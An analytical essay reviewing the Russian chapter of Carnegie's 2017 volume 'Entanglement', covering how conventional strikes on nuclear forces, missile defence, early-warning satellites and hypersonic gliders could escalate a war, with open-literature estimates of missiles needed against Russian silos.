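# The Russian chapter in Carnegie's 2017 volume "Entanglement": non-nuclear weapons and the risk of nuclear war

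## The volume, its Russian authors and the war they feared

In nuclear strategy, entanglement means the overlap between nuclear and non-nuclear forces. The same missile may carry either kind of warhead, the same base may house both kinds of weapon, and a conventional weapon may be able to reach an opponent's nuclear forces or the systems that control them. Analysts worry that this overlap could turn a conventional war nuclear without either government wanting it. Acton, Arbatov and colleagues examined this risk in *Entanglement* (2017), a short volume from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington.

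James Acton, co-director of Carnegie's Nuclear Policy Program, edited the book. It contains his preface, a Russian chapter of about 36 pages by Alexey Arbatov, Vladimir Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov, a Chinese chapter by Tong Zhao and Li Bin, and a closing chapter in which Acton gives a US view of the policy implications. He argued that the project was needed because nearly everyone debating entanglement was American, and nearly all of them had a war between the United States and China in mind. He thought the absence of Russian and Chinese views was a serious weakness, because escalation depends so much on what each side believes the other is doing. He asked the Russian and Chinese teams to judge how likely entanglement is to make a war escalate, and to say where their own opinion differs from what strategists in their country generally think.

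To find out, the researchers held interviews and workshops with current and former officials, military officers, people from the defence industry and analysts outside government, all of whom were promised anonymity. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a separate grant-making foundation, supported the work. None of the Russian chapter's 54 notes cites these conversations; they cite official documents, speeches, scholarship and many articles from the Russian military press. When the authors write that an idea is "widely accepted in Russia", readers can check only the published evidence.

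### The three authors

The volume lists Arbatov as head of the Center for International Security at IMEMO, the Primakov National Research Institute of World Economy and International Relations in Moscow, and Dvorkin as a principal researcher there. IMEMO, founded in 1956, is a state institution that belongs to the Russian Academy of Sciences and has 375 researchers. In its *About Us*, IMEMO says its purpose is to give political decision-makers reliable analysis, though it also describes its research as independent and non-partisan.

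Arbatov was a member of the Soviet delegation at the talks on START I, the first treaty to reduce long-range nuclear arms, and sat in the Duma, the lower house of parliament, from 1994 to 2003, according to the biography in NTI's *Untangling the Knot of Strategic Arms Control*. He was deputy chairman of the Duma's Defense Committee. Dvorkin, a retired major general, began as a test engineer on the first Soviet missile submarines. He then worked at the Defence Ministry's Fourth Central Research Institute from 1962 to 2001 and ran it from 1993, according to IMEMO's *Vladimir Dvorkin*. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes the institute as the think tank of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based missiles, and Dvorkin as a main drafter of the nuclear section of Russian military doctrine.

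Topychkanov, a historian by training who has written mostly on South Asia and missile defence, is listed in the volume only as a fellow of the Carnegie Moscow Center. Carnegie Endowment's *Petr Topychkanov* profile also lists him as a senior researcher at Arbatov's centre at IMEMO since 2009. Arbatov and Dvorkin had both earlier held positions at Carnegie's Moscow office. The indefinite article in the chapter's title, "Entanglement as a New Security Threat: A Russian Perspective", is therefore well chosen, because the chapter gives the view of one circle of arms-control specialists with good connections in Moscow and long ties to Carnegie.

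### What entanglement and inadvertent escalation mean

Acton distinguishes three forms of entanglement, and Russia has examples of each. The first is dual-use weapons, such as the ground-launched Iskander missile, which can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. The second is the mixing of nuclear and non-nuclear forces and their support, as when Russia keeps its missile submarines at the same bases as its ordinary warships. The third, which Acton considers most important, is the non-nuclear threat to nuclear weapons and to their C3I, the command, control, communication and information systems a state uses to warn and direct its forces. A cruise missile aimed at an early-warning radar would be an example.

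Inadvertent escalation occurs when a conventional war turns nuclear through actions that neither side meant to have that effect. For example, American aircraft might bomb a Russian naval base to sink attack submarines and also destroy nuclear-armed submarines moored beside them. Moscow might conclude that a campaign against its nuclear forces had begun and order a nuclear strike. The order would be deliberate, but neither side would have intended to create the situation in which Moscow felt compelled to give it. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, describes the same mechanism for command systems, where strikes on equipment used in both conventional and nuclear war would degrade the target's nuclear command and control, whatever the attacker intended.

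This differs from deliberate first use, where a government chooses in advance to use nuclear weapons to win or stop a war. It also differs from a technical accident, such as a computer fault or an unauthorised launch, which could happen in peacetime without any attack. The Russian authors do not strictly separate these categories. They count a planned, limited nuclear response to a conventional attack as a form of entanglement, and they fear that new weapons will make false alarms more dangerous. Their subject is all the ways a local war could become a global nuclear one.

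Much of the danger comes from how little time leaders may have to decide. An attacker who first destroyed enough intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in their silos or on their mobile launchers would weaken any reply. One answer is launch under attack, which means firing one's own missiles after detecting an incoming strike but before it lands. The authors, who pair it with launch on warning, call it Russia's main but not exclusive operational concept for a large-scale nuclear war. It makes the missiles harder to destroy on the ground, but leaves leaders only a few minutes to make a decision about nuclear war based on warning data.

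These ideas were not new in 2017. Acton traces the first serious work on them to the 1980s, when the worry was a US-Soviet war, and the Atlantic Council (2021) counts Barry Posen's 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation* among the most important contributions. The Russian chapter's new contribution was its account of why strategists in Moscow paid these ideas so little attention.

### A war that nobody chooses

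That account begins with Clausewitz, the Prussian general who treated war as a continuation of politics. In the Carnegie Endowment chapter, the authors argue that contemporary Russian strategists have absorbed this idea so thoroughly that they assume any use of force, including nuclear weapons, would be rational. This assumption is reassuring, because every great power would suffer devastating damage in a nuclear war and so none would consciously start one. Calculations support this view, since neither Russia nor the United States could strike first and reduce the damage from retaliation to an acceptable level. By this reasoning, a nuclear war is extremely unlikely.

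The authors accept the calculations that deterrence between Russia and the United States is stable, in the sense that neither can disarm the other. But they don't conclude that nuclear war will not happen, because it could start without anyone choosing it as a policy. Wars between great powers can also grow from a series of military moves in which each side believes it is defending itself, even while it attacks, and sees the other's response as aggression or wild overreaction.

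Their example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. Neither side wanted war and both feared it, yet the authors think "sheer luck" saved the world at several points. They add that the Suez crisis of 1956–1957, the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 also threatened to escalate. They do not say which incidents in 1962 turned on luck, and a believer in rational deterrence could read the same list as five crises in which leaders stopped in time. The authors reply that the world has since become harder to manage. Relations have soured over Syria and Ukraine, and both sides now have new non-nuclear weapons that could be used against nuclear forces, as well as what the authors call exotic ideas about small nuclear strikes.

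The authors say that Russian thinking "largely" overlooks unintended war, and they note one exception themselves, the official foreign policy concept of 2016. The Military Doctrine that the Russian Federation (2014) adopted is another, partial exception. Under its definition, a large-scale war may result from the escalation of an armed conflict or of a local or regional war, so the government plainly knew that small wars can grow. But the definition doesn't address the authors' concern, which is that they might grow against the wishes of both sides.

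Arbatov (2016) had already offered an explanation for the blind spot in *The Hidden Side of the U.S.-Russian Strategic Confrontation*. He wrote that Soviet and Russian leaders never accepted that their own nuclear posture could make war more likely in a crisis. In the United States, Congress and civilian experts argued for two decades over whether weapons built to destroy Soviet missiles would tempt someone to strike first. There was no similar debate in Moscow, where the military kept nuclear planning almost entirely to itself. In his view, the procedure for authorising a launch also reflects this military control. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a nuclear briefcase, but the president's constitutional successors do not.

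### Air-space war

Russian strategists prepared for what they called air-space war, a large conflict fought mainly by air, missile and space attack. The concept was becoming central to Russian defence strategy by 2017, and in August 2015 the government had merged its air force and its air-space defence troops into a single service, the Air-Space Forces. Yet the Russian chapter describes air-space war as one of the least defined concepts in the country's strategic thought.

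The official texts support the authors' account. Under the 2014 doctrine the armed forces must give the commander-in-chief timely warning of an air-space attack, defend critical sites and stand ready to repel such an attack. The doctrine opens by defining thirteen terms, including "military security" and "non-nuclear deterrence", but air-space attack is not one of them. The authors overstate the importance of these duties when they call them the military's most important task, because the doctrine includes them only as two entries in an unranked list of nineteen.

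The authors complain that military writers have filled journals with articles on the organisation and equipment of air-space defence without saying what it is meant to stop. Those writers call the threat "means of air-space attack", and the authors consider each weapon the term could cover. Aircraft and cruise missiles barely involve space; satellites guide and inform them, but satellites serve armies and navies too, and nobody speaks of "ground-space" war. Long-range ballistic missiles do travel through space, but they have done so for more than sixty years, and there is no defence against a massed attack by them. Boost-glide weapons, which are launched by rocket and then glide at hypersonic speed, fly mostly in the upper atmosphere, and in 2017 nobody yet knew what they could do. The last possibility is weapons stationed in orbit to strike the earth, which did not exist.

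The authors' more damaging objection is to the plan behind this vague term. They argue that the plan's framers never say whether air-space war is nuclear or non-nuclear, and that it fails either way. The Air-Space Forces could do little more than sound the alarm against a large attack with nuclear-armed ballistic missiles. It is also hard to see how the war could stay conventional with bombs and cruise missiles falling day after day on Russia's nuclear forces and their C3I.

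The authors have to infer what kind of war Russian strategists imagine, and they say so. In all likelihood it resembles NATO's 1999 campaign against Yugoslavia or the American-led wars against Iraq, but with Russia as the target. Air and missile strikes would go on for days or weeks, while Russia defended itself and hit back with long-range conventional weapons, and the war would end better for Russia than those wars did for Yugoslavia and Iraq. Soviet military leaders expected something very different. Until the mid-1980s, they thought a major war would probably open in Europe with the early use of hundreds of tactical nuclear weapons, and in one version it would end within hours or days. A long conventional phase gives both sides far more time to hit a nuclear target by mistake.

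The conventional phase is not supposed to last for ever, either. Sergei Sukhanov, chief designer at Vympel, a company that designs strategic defence systems, argued in 2010 that Russia could not shield the whole country from such a campaign and should deter it with a nuclear operation limited enough to avoid escalation. The authors think it is dangerous to hope that escalation could be avoided. They also doubt that Russia faced such a threat, since on the information available to them the United States had neither the means nor the plans to wage a non-nuclear air-space war against it.

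The authors suggest that serious people built a strategy on this fear because it filled a gap. Mutual assured destruction had made grand war planning pointless, and the end of the Cold War then removed the only opponent that Soviet officers and weapons designers had thought worthy of them. Terrorists and rogue states were a poor substitute. The wars in Yugoslavia and Iraq presented a new high-technology challenge, and frightening threats to describe to politicians when budgets came up. This explanation is plausible, and Dvorkin spent four decades inside the institutions it describes, but the authors cite no document or witness for it. Sukhanov's article also fits it awkwardly, because his company designs defensive systems and he wrote that defence could not solve the problem. The fear of a Yugoslav-style campaign may therefore have been sincere as well as useful for winning budgets.

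When the Russian government announced its armaments programme to 2020, air-space defence accounted for about 20 percent of the cost, or 3.4 trillion rubles ($106 billion at the time). The authors call it the programme's largest component. The plan covered new warning radars and satellites, 28 regiments of S-400 air-defence missiles, 38 battalions of the more advanced S-500, and up to 3,000 interceptors for the two systems, with three new factories to make them.

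Both the share and the ranking look somewhat high. Riddle's *Russia's GPV-2027 State Arms Programme* puts the programme at 19.4 trillion rubles for military purposes, which would make air-space defence's share closer to 17.5 percent. The blog Russian Defense Policy cites a Russian military weekly's figure of 4.7 trillion rubles originally planned for the navy. The comparison is rough, because the navy is a branch of the forces, while air-space defence is a purpose that may involve several branches. The authors expected Russia's economic troubles to slow the programme without changing its direction. By Riddle's figures, the government financed only about 9 trillion rubles of the whole plan between 2011 and 2017.

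## Conventional precision strikes and missile defence

Russia's plans for air-space war reflected its leaders' more specific fear that the United States might attempt a conventional disarming strike, an attack with non-nuclear weapons meant to destroy Russia's nuclear forces before Moscow could use them. According to the chapter, President Vladimir Putin raised this at two successive meetings of the Valdai Discussion Club, an annual conference of Russian and foreign experts. In October 2014 he said that if countries gave up nuclear weapons or cut them sharply, those leading in precision weapons would gain a clear military advantage. A year later he said that a strategy for a disarming first strike already existed and included long-range non-nuclear weapons.

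Dmitry Rogozin, the deputy prime minister who oversaw the defence industry, said in June 2013 that precision weapons could destroy 90 percent of Russia's strategic forces within several hours. Pavel Sozinov, chief designer at the air-defence manufacturer Almaz-Antey, expected the United States to have 6,500 to 7,000 cruise missiles able to reach key Russian sites by 2015–2016, about 5,000 of them at sea. The chapter repeats Rogozin's figure without any calculation to support it, and expresses doubt that such a strike could work.

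### Soft targets

A conventional warhead could easily destroy early-warning radars, submarines in port, bombers on their airfields, command posts near the surface and the light shelters that house mobile ICBMs, provided the weapon had enough range and good targeting data. The authors accept this, and they report a real debate in Russia only about hardened sites, chiefly missile silos.

Most of Russia's deployed strategic warheads are on soft targets, namely submarines, mobile ICBMs and bombers. Plesch and Galileo (2024), in *Masters of the Air*, a study from SOAS in London, give figures that add up to about 2,820 warheads, though they warn that the numbers are uncertain. Submarines carry 992, mobile ICBMs 738 and bombers 586, while only about 500 are on missiles in silos. The submarines, mobile ICBMs and bombers are exposed at their bases and much harder to find once they have left, so the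 result of a disarming strike would depend heavily on whether Russia had time to disperse them.

Strategists in Europe now openly discuss striking some of the same targets. In *Conventional Prompt Strike in European Military Power*, a Royal United Services Institute paper, Kaushal considers how European missiles could hit Russian early-warning radars, interceptor bases and missile stores to open the way for further air attacks. The strikes would be meant to help win a conventional campaign, but an officer in Moscow could easily mistake the first salvo for the start of a disarming strike.

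### The silos at Tatishchevo

The chapter's discussion of silos relies on a 2015 article by three Russian specialists, Dmitry Akhmerov, Yevgeny Akhmerov and Marat Valeev. They argued that an attacker would need a great many conventional warheads, because these are much weaker than nuclear ones, and even more if Russia jammed their guidance. Missiles fired from different places at several hundred silos would arrive at different times. The attacker would have to check the damage and strike again, perhaps over more than a day, and Russia could launch its surviving missiles in the meantime. Russia would probably also have noticed the preparations and put its forces on alert.

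The article's figures are for Tatishchevo, a missile field in the Saratov region with about 90 silos. To be 95 percent certain of hitting one silo, an attacker would need 14 cruise missiles with a circular error probable (CEP) of 5 metres, meaning that half land within 5 metres of the aim point. With a CEP of 8 metres, the attacker would need 35 missiles per silo, or 3,150 for the whole field.

The chapter doesn't show how the three writers reached these figures, but a standard model reproduces them. Suppose that a missile destroys a silo if it lands within a lethal radius *r*, and otherwise does nothing. The chance *p* that one missile succeeds, and the number *n* needed for 95 percent confidence, are then:

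p = 1 − 2^(−(r/CEP)²)

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If destroying a silo takes 14 missiles accurate to 5 metres, each has about a 19 percent chance of success, which implies a lethal radius of 2.8 metres. If it takes 35 missiles accurate to 8 metres, each has an 8 percent chance, and the lethal radius is almost exactly the same. The two figures are therefore consistent, and both rest on the assumption that a conventional warhead has to land practically on the silo's lid.

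Under this model the number of missiles needed grows with the square of the CEP, so small gains in accuracy matter a great deal. At 3 metres the attacker needs about 5 missiles per silo, or 450 for Tatishchevo. The chapter does not make this calculation or report that the article does. The calculation assumes that every missile works and gets past the defences, and that each one misses independently of the others. Jamming would break the last assumption by pushing many missiles off course together.

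| Assumption | Chance that one missile destroys a silo | Missiles per silo | Missiles for 90 silos |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEP of 8 m | 8% | 35 | 3,150 |
| CEP of 5 m | 19% | 14 | 1,260 |
| CEP of 3 m | 45% | 5 | 450 |
| Snyder's estimate, taken as 90% | 90% | 2 | 180 |

The last row comes from Snyder (2024), *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, the most direct technical challenge to the chapter. Snyder worked out how far from a silo a conventional warhead could land and still disable the missile inside by comparing the ground shock from a nuclear explosion at the surface with that from a conventional warhead exploding underground. He found that American cruise missiles would typically succeed well over 90 percent of the time, about as often as nuclear ballistic missiles. At a CEP of 5 metres, a 90 percent success rate implies a lethal radius of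 about 9 metres, more than three times the Russian figure. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about what a near miss does to a silo.

Sanchez (2025), in *The Counter-Silo Capabilities of Conventional Prompt Strike Weapons*, reached a similar conclusion about American hypersonic weapons, assuming they achieve their intended accuracy. This worry now extends beyond Russia. A Pentagon-funded Carnegie Endowment study (2022) of the future American ICBM force forecast that precision conventional weapons would make silos more vulnerable in the medium term.

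Even with a 95 percent chance of destroying each silo, an attacker would on average leave four or five of the 90 missiles intact, and would have only about a 1 percent chance of destroying them all. To be 95 percent sure of destroying every one, an attacker with a 3-metre CEP would need to fire 13 missiles at each silo, or 1,170 in all.

### Missiles held and time to react

The chapter says the United States does not have enough cruise missiles to attack all the silo fields at once, but its count of those missiles is probably too high. It lists roughly 5,700 Tomahawks: more than 600 on four converted Ohio-class submarines, 500 on attack submarines and about 4,560 on 84 cruisers and destroyers. These figures look like launch capacities rather than stocks. The Ohio figure assumes 154 missiles in every boat, and the surface ships would have to carry an average of 54 Tomahawks each, although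 they also need room for interceptors. Plesch and Galileo put the actual American stock at 4,400 Tomahawks, but they add 3,500 air-launched JASSM cruise missiles, which the chapter mentions but does not count.

Plesch and Galileo conclude from these stocks, and from what they see as weak Russian air defence and radar coverage, that the United States and its allies could plausibly destroy Russia's and China's nuclear forces without using nuclear weapons. They call the evidence "compelling – if not conclusive". Their totals overstate what could reach the targets. One extended-range JASSM flew about 1,000 kilometres in a 2022 trial, far enough to reach the silos at Kozelsk from Latvia, but the field near Irkutsk lies 2,400 kilometres inside Russian airspace. Plesch and Galileo put the most distant fields about two hours away, but at the speed they give for the missiles, the flight to Irkutsk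 would take more than two and a half hours.

Plesch and Galileo's flight times to the nearer fields hardly differ from those in the Russian chapter. They estimate 53 minutes to Kozelsk and two hours to Tatishchevo, while the chapter allows two to two and a half hours for cruise missiles in general. The main disagreement is whether Russia would detect the attack. If it did, two hours would be ample time to launch its own missiles. Plesch and Galileo leave early-warning systems out of their assessment that the western silos are vulnerable, though they argue elsewhere that subsonic missiles are hard for Russian radars to detect and that drone swarms could overwhelm the radars.

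Rogozin's 90 percent looks very high next to a rough estimate that Arbatov later gave in *Nuclear Metamorphoses*, an essay for the Russian International Affairs Council. He estimated that even after a massive nuclear attack, Russia would still have 700 to 800 warheads for a delayed response. To disarm Russia, a conventional attack would have to destroy more of the arsenal than a nuclear one, with weaker weapons. Snyder's work seriously weakens the chapter's argument about silos, but the problems of timing, concealment and dispersal remain, and they are enough to make a disarming strike reckless.

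### Why the fear persists

The authors suspect that Russian leaders worry less about the strike itself than about how they could deter it. A massive nuclear reply to a conventional attack would bring massive nuclear retaliation on Russia, so Washington might not believe that Moscow would order one. Russia's constant talk of the danger could make matters worse. If American planners took it as a sign that Moscow was unwilling to use nuclear weapons, they might start the campaign that Russia feared.

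Russia seems to have another option, a limited strategic strike. It would fire a few long-range nuclear weapons, most likely at the US homeland, to make the United States stop fighting and negotiate. Published official documents did not mention the idea, so the chapter draws on military writers, mainly Akhmerov, Akhmerov and Valeev, the three specialists who had dismissed the threat to the silos. In 2016 they wrote that the first nuclear strike should be small, "designed not to embitter, but to sober the aggressor". If it failed, Russia would increase the number and power of the weapons. They thought a limited American reply more likely than a massive one, partly because the idea of limited nuclear war came from the United States.

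This is weak evidence for a state policy, though Sukhanov had argued much the same in 2010. Rogozin also told the Duma in December 2013 that Russia would answer an attack with nuclear weapons "in certain circumstances", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Warns of Nuclear Response to US Global Strike Program* (2013). The chapter describes two ways this could happen. Moscow might retaliate early, while conventional missiles were still landing on its nuclear forces. Or it might strike first at the airfields, naval bases and command facilities supporting an American campaign, if it believed the campaign was about to target those forces.

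They think both would probably end in a general nuclear war, because nothing obliges the other side to limit its response. They add that such plans could be disastrous in the hands of a "cocky, inexperienced, and strategically ignorant leader". In his later essay, Arbatov explained that the idea still appeals to strategists because they assume each country would stop short of a full exchange, which would be suicidal for both. They then use the stability of deterrence as an argument for using a few nuclear weapons.

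### Missile defence

American missile defences add to Russian fears of a conventional strike. In one argument, which the authors call simplistic, such a strike would destroy 90 percent of Russia's strategic missiles and interceptors would shoot down the remaining 50 or 60. In 2017 Russian estimates put the number of American interceptors at more than 300, and Lieutenant General Viktor Poznikhir of the General Staff projected more than 1,000 by 2020.

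Whether that projection came true depends on which interceptors one counts. By Plesch and Galileo's figures, the United States had about 1,500 SM-6 missiles alone by 2024, but the navy originally designed the SM-6 for air defence and strikes on land. The United States had 44 Ground-Based Interceptors in Alaska and California, which it built specifically to stop ICBMs. The ship-launched SM-3 falls between these two types. One shot down a mock ICBM in a 2020 test, but Plesch and Galileo say experts disagree widely about how well it would work in war.

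Comparing the number of interceptors with the number of missiles is misleading because one missile can release several warheads. In Plesch and Galileo's tables a mobile Yars ICBM carries four, so 50 or 60 surviving Yars could release 200 to 240 warheads, plus any decoys. Stefanovich (2025), who works in Arbatov's centre at IMEMO, writes in *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization* that missile defence has had limited success so far and that attack keeps its general advantage. He doesn't rule out a breakthrough.

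The other argument is more convincing. A defence that cannot stop a massive attack might still stop the handful of warheads in a limited strategic strike. If the United States fired four interceptors at each warhead, 44 interceptors could engage eleven warheads. Russia would then have to send more missiles, which would make the strike look less limited, or find another way through. According to the chapter, Moscow sees gliders as one such way. Russian sources also openly present the dual-use Iskander missiles in Kaliningrad as a means of attacking the American interceptor site in Poland.

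Current American plans strengthen both arguments. Earlier administrations said that they built homeland defences against states such as North Korea. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered work on a far larger shield, later named Golden Dome, which would include interceptors in orbit and also defend against peer powers. The shield has not been built, but Russian officials can now cite it as a declared American aim. According to a paper carried by The Republic of Agora (2025), Moscow is also likely to treat European missile defences and long-range conventional missiles as supplements to the American nuclear arsenal, although Russia would not necessarily lose its ability to retaliate.

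### Shared bases and the attack of June 2025

A war could also reach Russia's nuclear forces without anyone planning a disarming strike, because of shared bases and dual-use weapons. The authors think this is most likely to involve tactical nuclear weapons, but strategic bombers and missile submarines also share bases with conventional forces. They say Russia arranged its bases this way to save money and simplify administration, not to shield its conventional forces behind the threat of nuclear escalation.

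Bombers in the air create a similar danger. Russia might send some on conventional missions while others patrolled with nuclear weapons to avoid being destroyed on the ground. A NATO fighter pilot could not reliably tell them apart. The authors conclude that in a war between Russia and NATO, attacks on strategic bases and radars would most likely lead to rapid nuclear escalation.

Russian policy later moved closer to that warning. The 2014 doctrine allowed nuclear use against a conventional attack only if the attack threatened the existence of the state. A 2020 policy document, which Arbatov quotes in RIAC's *Nuclear Metamorphoses*, added attacks on critical sites whose loss could disrupt a nuclear response. Putin approved a new version on 19 November 2024, and Stefanovich notes that it names drones and hypersonic weapons among the threats. The 2024 version also allows nuclear use if there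 is reliable information that aircraft, cruise missiles or drones have taken off en masse and crossed the Russian border, a condition that covers the air-space attack described in the military journals.

Just over six months later, in June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russia's bomber bases with small drones launched from cargo trucks inside Russia, after 18 months of preparation. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, says 40 aircraft were successfully targeted, close to Ukraine's own claim, including Tu-95 and Tu-22 bombers. Both types can carry nuclear weapons, but Russia had been using them to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, and this entanglement had made part of its nuclear force a reasonable target in a conventional war.

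Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This counts against the idea that any serious damage to its strategic forces would set off escalation, and against Arbatov's 2023 claim that missile and drone strikes deep inside Russia and Ukraine were the most direct path to it. But it is a weak test of the chapter, which is about a war with NATO. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and could not have followed up with a disarming strike, and Russia's submarines and ICBMs were undamaged. The same losses during an American air campaign would have looked far more threatening.

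### Notice of massed missiles

The Russian chapter proposes reducing the danger through agreements against the "tacit massing" of ships and aircraft within range of the other side's strategic targets. The United States would give notice, with a credible explanation, before it moved aircraft and surface ships to forward positions or sent more cruise-missile submarines to sea than usual. If it did so without notice, Russia would treat this as a warning and put its forces on high alert. Acton's closing chapter asks both governments to assess the idea.

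Advance warning suits the problem well, since it would give Russia time to send its submarines to sea and move its mobile missiles out of their shelters. It also has a drawback that the chapter does not discuss. In a crisis over the Baltic, the United States would want to move forces forward for purely conventional reasons, perhaps without telling Moscow where they were going. Russia would respond by raising its nuclear alert when a mistake was most likely.

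Newer ways of launching missiles have made it harder to see forces massing. Plesch and Galileo describe Rapid Dragon, an American system that drops pallets of cruise missiles from unmodified cargo aircraft, which can fly ordinary transport missions at other times. The US Navy has also fired an interceptor from a launcher inside a shipping container. The Ukrainian drones travelled towards the bomber bases by truck, so counting ships or aircraft would not have revealed them.

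## Early warning, satellites and hypersonic gliders

If Russia misses the preparations for an attack, it has to detect the missiles in flight. Its early-warning system detects ballistic missiles in two stages. Satellites detect the launch within the first few minutes, and Russia starts preparing its own missiles. Ground radars then track the incoming warheads and confirm the attack ten to fifteen minutes before they land. According to the Carnegie chapter, Russia would probably wait for this confirmation before launching anything.

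Dvorkin, who co-wrote the chapter, explained in *Stabilizing Decisions* (2015) that Russia's older satellites could show where missiles had taken off and how large the attack might be, but only early-warning radars could calculate where the missiles were going. He expected newer satellites to make rough estimates of the trajectories, with the radars still supplying most of the data.

The authors think Russia depends on launching under attack much more than the United States does, because its strategic force consists mainly of ICBMs in silos, with several warheads each. An attacker knows where the silos are, and one hit can destroy several warheads. By Plesch and Galileo's count, however, missiles in silos carry less than a fifth of Russia's deployed strategic warheads. Mobile ICBMs also need warning if they are still in their shelters, and including them raises the share to about 44 percent.

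The Russian chapter also says that launching under attack is not feasible without satellites to give the first alarm. Yet Russia had no working warning satellites between late 2014 and November 2015, and Dvorkin stressed during that gap that the decision to launch depended on the radars anyway. The satellites mainly provide extra time to prepare.

The Soviet Union may have been even more cautious. Gennady Khromov, who worked with its Military-Industrial Commission from the 1960s, wrote that the leadership could order a launch under attack only after the first nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Under such a rule, a false alarm alone would not lead to a launch. It is not publicly known whether Russia kept the rule.

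### Satellites as targets

In Russian thinking, the United States and NATO would have better long-range precision weapons in a conventional war, but these weapons depend on satellites for reconnaissance, navigation and communication. The chapter calls this dependence a vulnerability that Russia "cannot fail to take advantage of". It quotes specialists at Vympel, Sukhanov's company, who argued in 2008 that threatening to destroy satellites could deter an aggressor, and that destroying them could be decisive without harming the population.

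Reconnaissance satellites in low orbit would be the most likely first targets. With longer-range weapons, either side could also attack navigation satellites in medium orbits and communication satellites higher up. Some communication satellites also carry orders to missile submarines at sea and bombers on patrol, and in a crisis both countries would send out as many of these submarines and bombers as possible. Attacking those satellites to weaken a conventional campaign would therefore also damage nuclear command.

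Early-warning satellites use the same high orbits as many communication satellites. Some are geostationary, staying above one point on the equator, and others follow long ellipses. The Russian chapter therefore argues that attacks on communication satellites would have a "very high probability" of destroying a few warning satellites by mistake. Moscow might then conclude that a disarming strike had begun and start preparing to launch.

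The chapter's argument is weakest where it infers from shared orbits that an attacker could destroy a satellite by accident, and it does not explain how this would happen. Bombs aimed at one submarine can easily hit another at the same pier, but satellites are much further apart. One degree of the geostationary ring is about 740 kilometres long, and a weapon would have to home in on a particular satellite, although the attacker might still misidentify its target.

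The estimate also fits badly with the authors' view that warning satellites would probably be spared in a non-nuclear war. They say Moscow believes Washington understands how dangerous such an attack would be. In a limited strategic strike, each side also has a reason to leave the other's warning satellites alone, so that both can see the strike is limited. But the authors cannot rule out a deliberate attack, because disabling warning satellites might help the few missiles in a limited strike get past American defences.

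Their other qualification is that Russia, after losing a satellite, would probably still wait until its radars confirmed an attack or someone destroyed them. Working radars can show that no missiles are coming, but if Russia lost both, the losses would look like evidence of an attack. The failures of 2014 did not cause a nuclear crisis because nobody was attacking Russian satellites. During a war, Moscow could easily mistake an ordinary breakdown for an attack.

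Both countries had worked on anti-satellite weapons since the Cold War. The United States kept nuclear-armed interceptors on two Pacific islands from 1963 to 1974, and in 2008 it destroyed one of its own failing satellites with a ship-launched SM-3. The Soviet Union made its first successful interception in orbit in 1968 and had an anti-satellite weapon in service from 1978 until Russia withdrew it in 1993. In 2009 Vladimir Popovkin, then deputy defence minister, said Russia was following a "Lego" principle, developing the parts of such weapons separately and assembling them only if a clear threat emerged. He said two of the systems Russia had preserved could reach geostationary orbit. The chapter judged that neither country had a dedicated anti-satellite weapon in operation in 2017, so the danger to warning satellites was mostly a future one.

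Since then Russian military writers have paid more attention to low orbits. In *Taking LEO Off the Board*, a study of Russian military journals and weapons programmes, Stein (2026) found writers who treat commercial networks such as Starlink as legitimate targets because these networks help Ukraine fight. This strongly supports the chapter's first premise. But the networks have so many satellites that they can keep working after losing some. Stein thinks this problem, together with American plans for interceptors in orbit, explains Russia's interest in a nuclear weapon that could destroy many satellites at once, including Russia's own. Russia launched a satellite that may have been testing electronics for such a weapon, but the satellite appears to have failed. Using the weapon would make the war nuclear at once, even without a misunderstanding over a warning satellite.

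### Gliders and the radar horizon

Boost-glide weapons would make warning satellites more important, because ground radars would detect the gliders so late. Satellites can detect the rocket launch, but the glider then flies far lower than a ballistic warhead and on a path that is hard to predict. Drawing on a 2013 book by Acton, the authors estimate that early-warning radars might detect a glider only three or four minutes before impact.

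The earth's curvature accounts for most of the difference. A radar on the ground can see an object 1,000 kilometres up from about 3,700 kilometres away, but an object 50 kilometres up from only about 800. A glider travelling at 4 kilometres per second covers that distance in a little over three minutes, which is about how much warning a target near the radar would get. Russia's warning radars are mostly near its borders, so a silo field far inland might get several more minutes, unless the glider flew around the radars' field of view.

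Three or four minutes would be too little time to launch ICBMs, so to launch under attack, Russia would have to act on satellite data alone. The authors think the resulting danger of a false alarm is probably the biggest risk gliders create. A glider launched from the United States would take 40 to 60 minutes to arrive, so Russian leaders could spend most of an hour knowing that something had been launched but not where it was going. They might also not know whether it was nuclear-armed, and the authors report that Moscow seriously suspected American gliders would be. If an attacker disabled the satellites first, Russia would have almost no warning of a glider attack.

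Russia's satellites are not in good enough condition for that role. *Early warning*, an online reference page on Russia's forces, records six launches of the current type since 2015 and says four satellites may have been operational in January 2026. The chapter reported two in 2017. Four should be enough for continuous coverage, but reliable detection would probably require ten. Even the figure of four is uncertain, because the site's *Blog archive* lists a post from 28 December 2025 saying the satellites were "not in good shape" and another four days later saying they "may not be dead yet". With so few satellites, Russia might miss a real launch or react to a false one.

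The authors doubt that the United States could disarm Russia with gliders. Conventional gliders might not be accurate enough to destroy silos. To hit mobile missiles, they would need either updated target information, which Russia could jam, or their own sensors. Using sensors would probably force them to slow down, making them easier to intercept. The United States would also need hundreds of gliders, which are expensive. By 2017 it had tested one intercontinental glider twice, and both flights ended after less than three minutes of gliding. A shorter-range design flew 3,800 kilometres in 2011, but its booster failed in the next test. The doubt about accuracy now looks like the weakest of these objections, given Sanchez's later findings on silos.

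Some Russian experts feared that even a few gliders could destroy the country's leadership and command centres. The Russian chapter in "Entanglement" calls this fear unfounded, because Russia has several ways to command its nuclear forces and some of its command centres could survive a direct nuclear hit.

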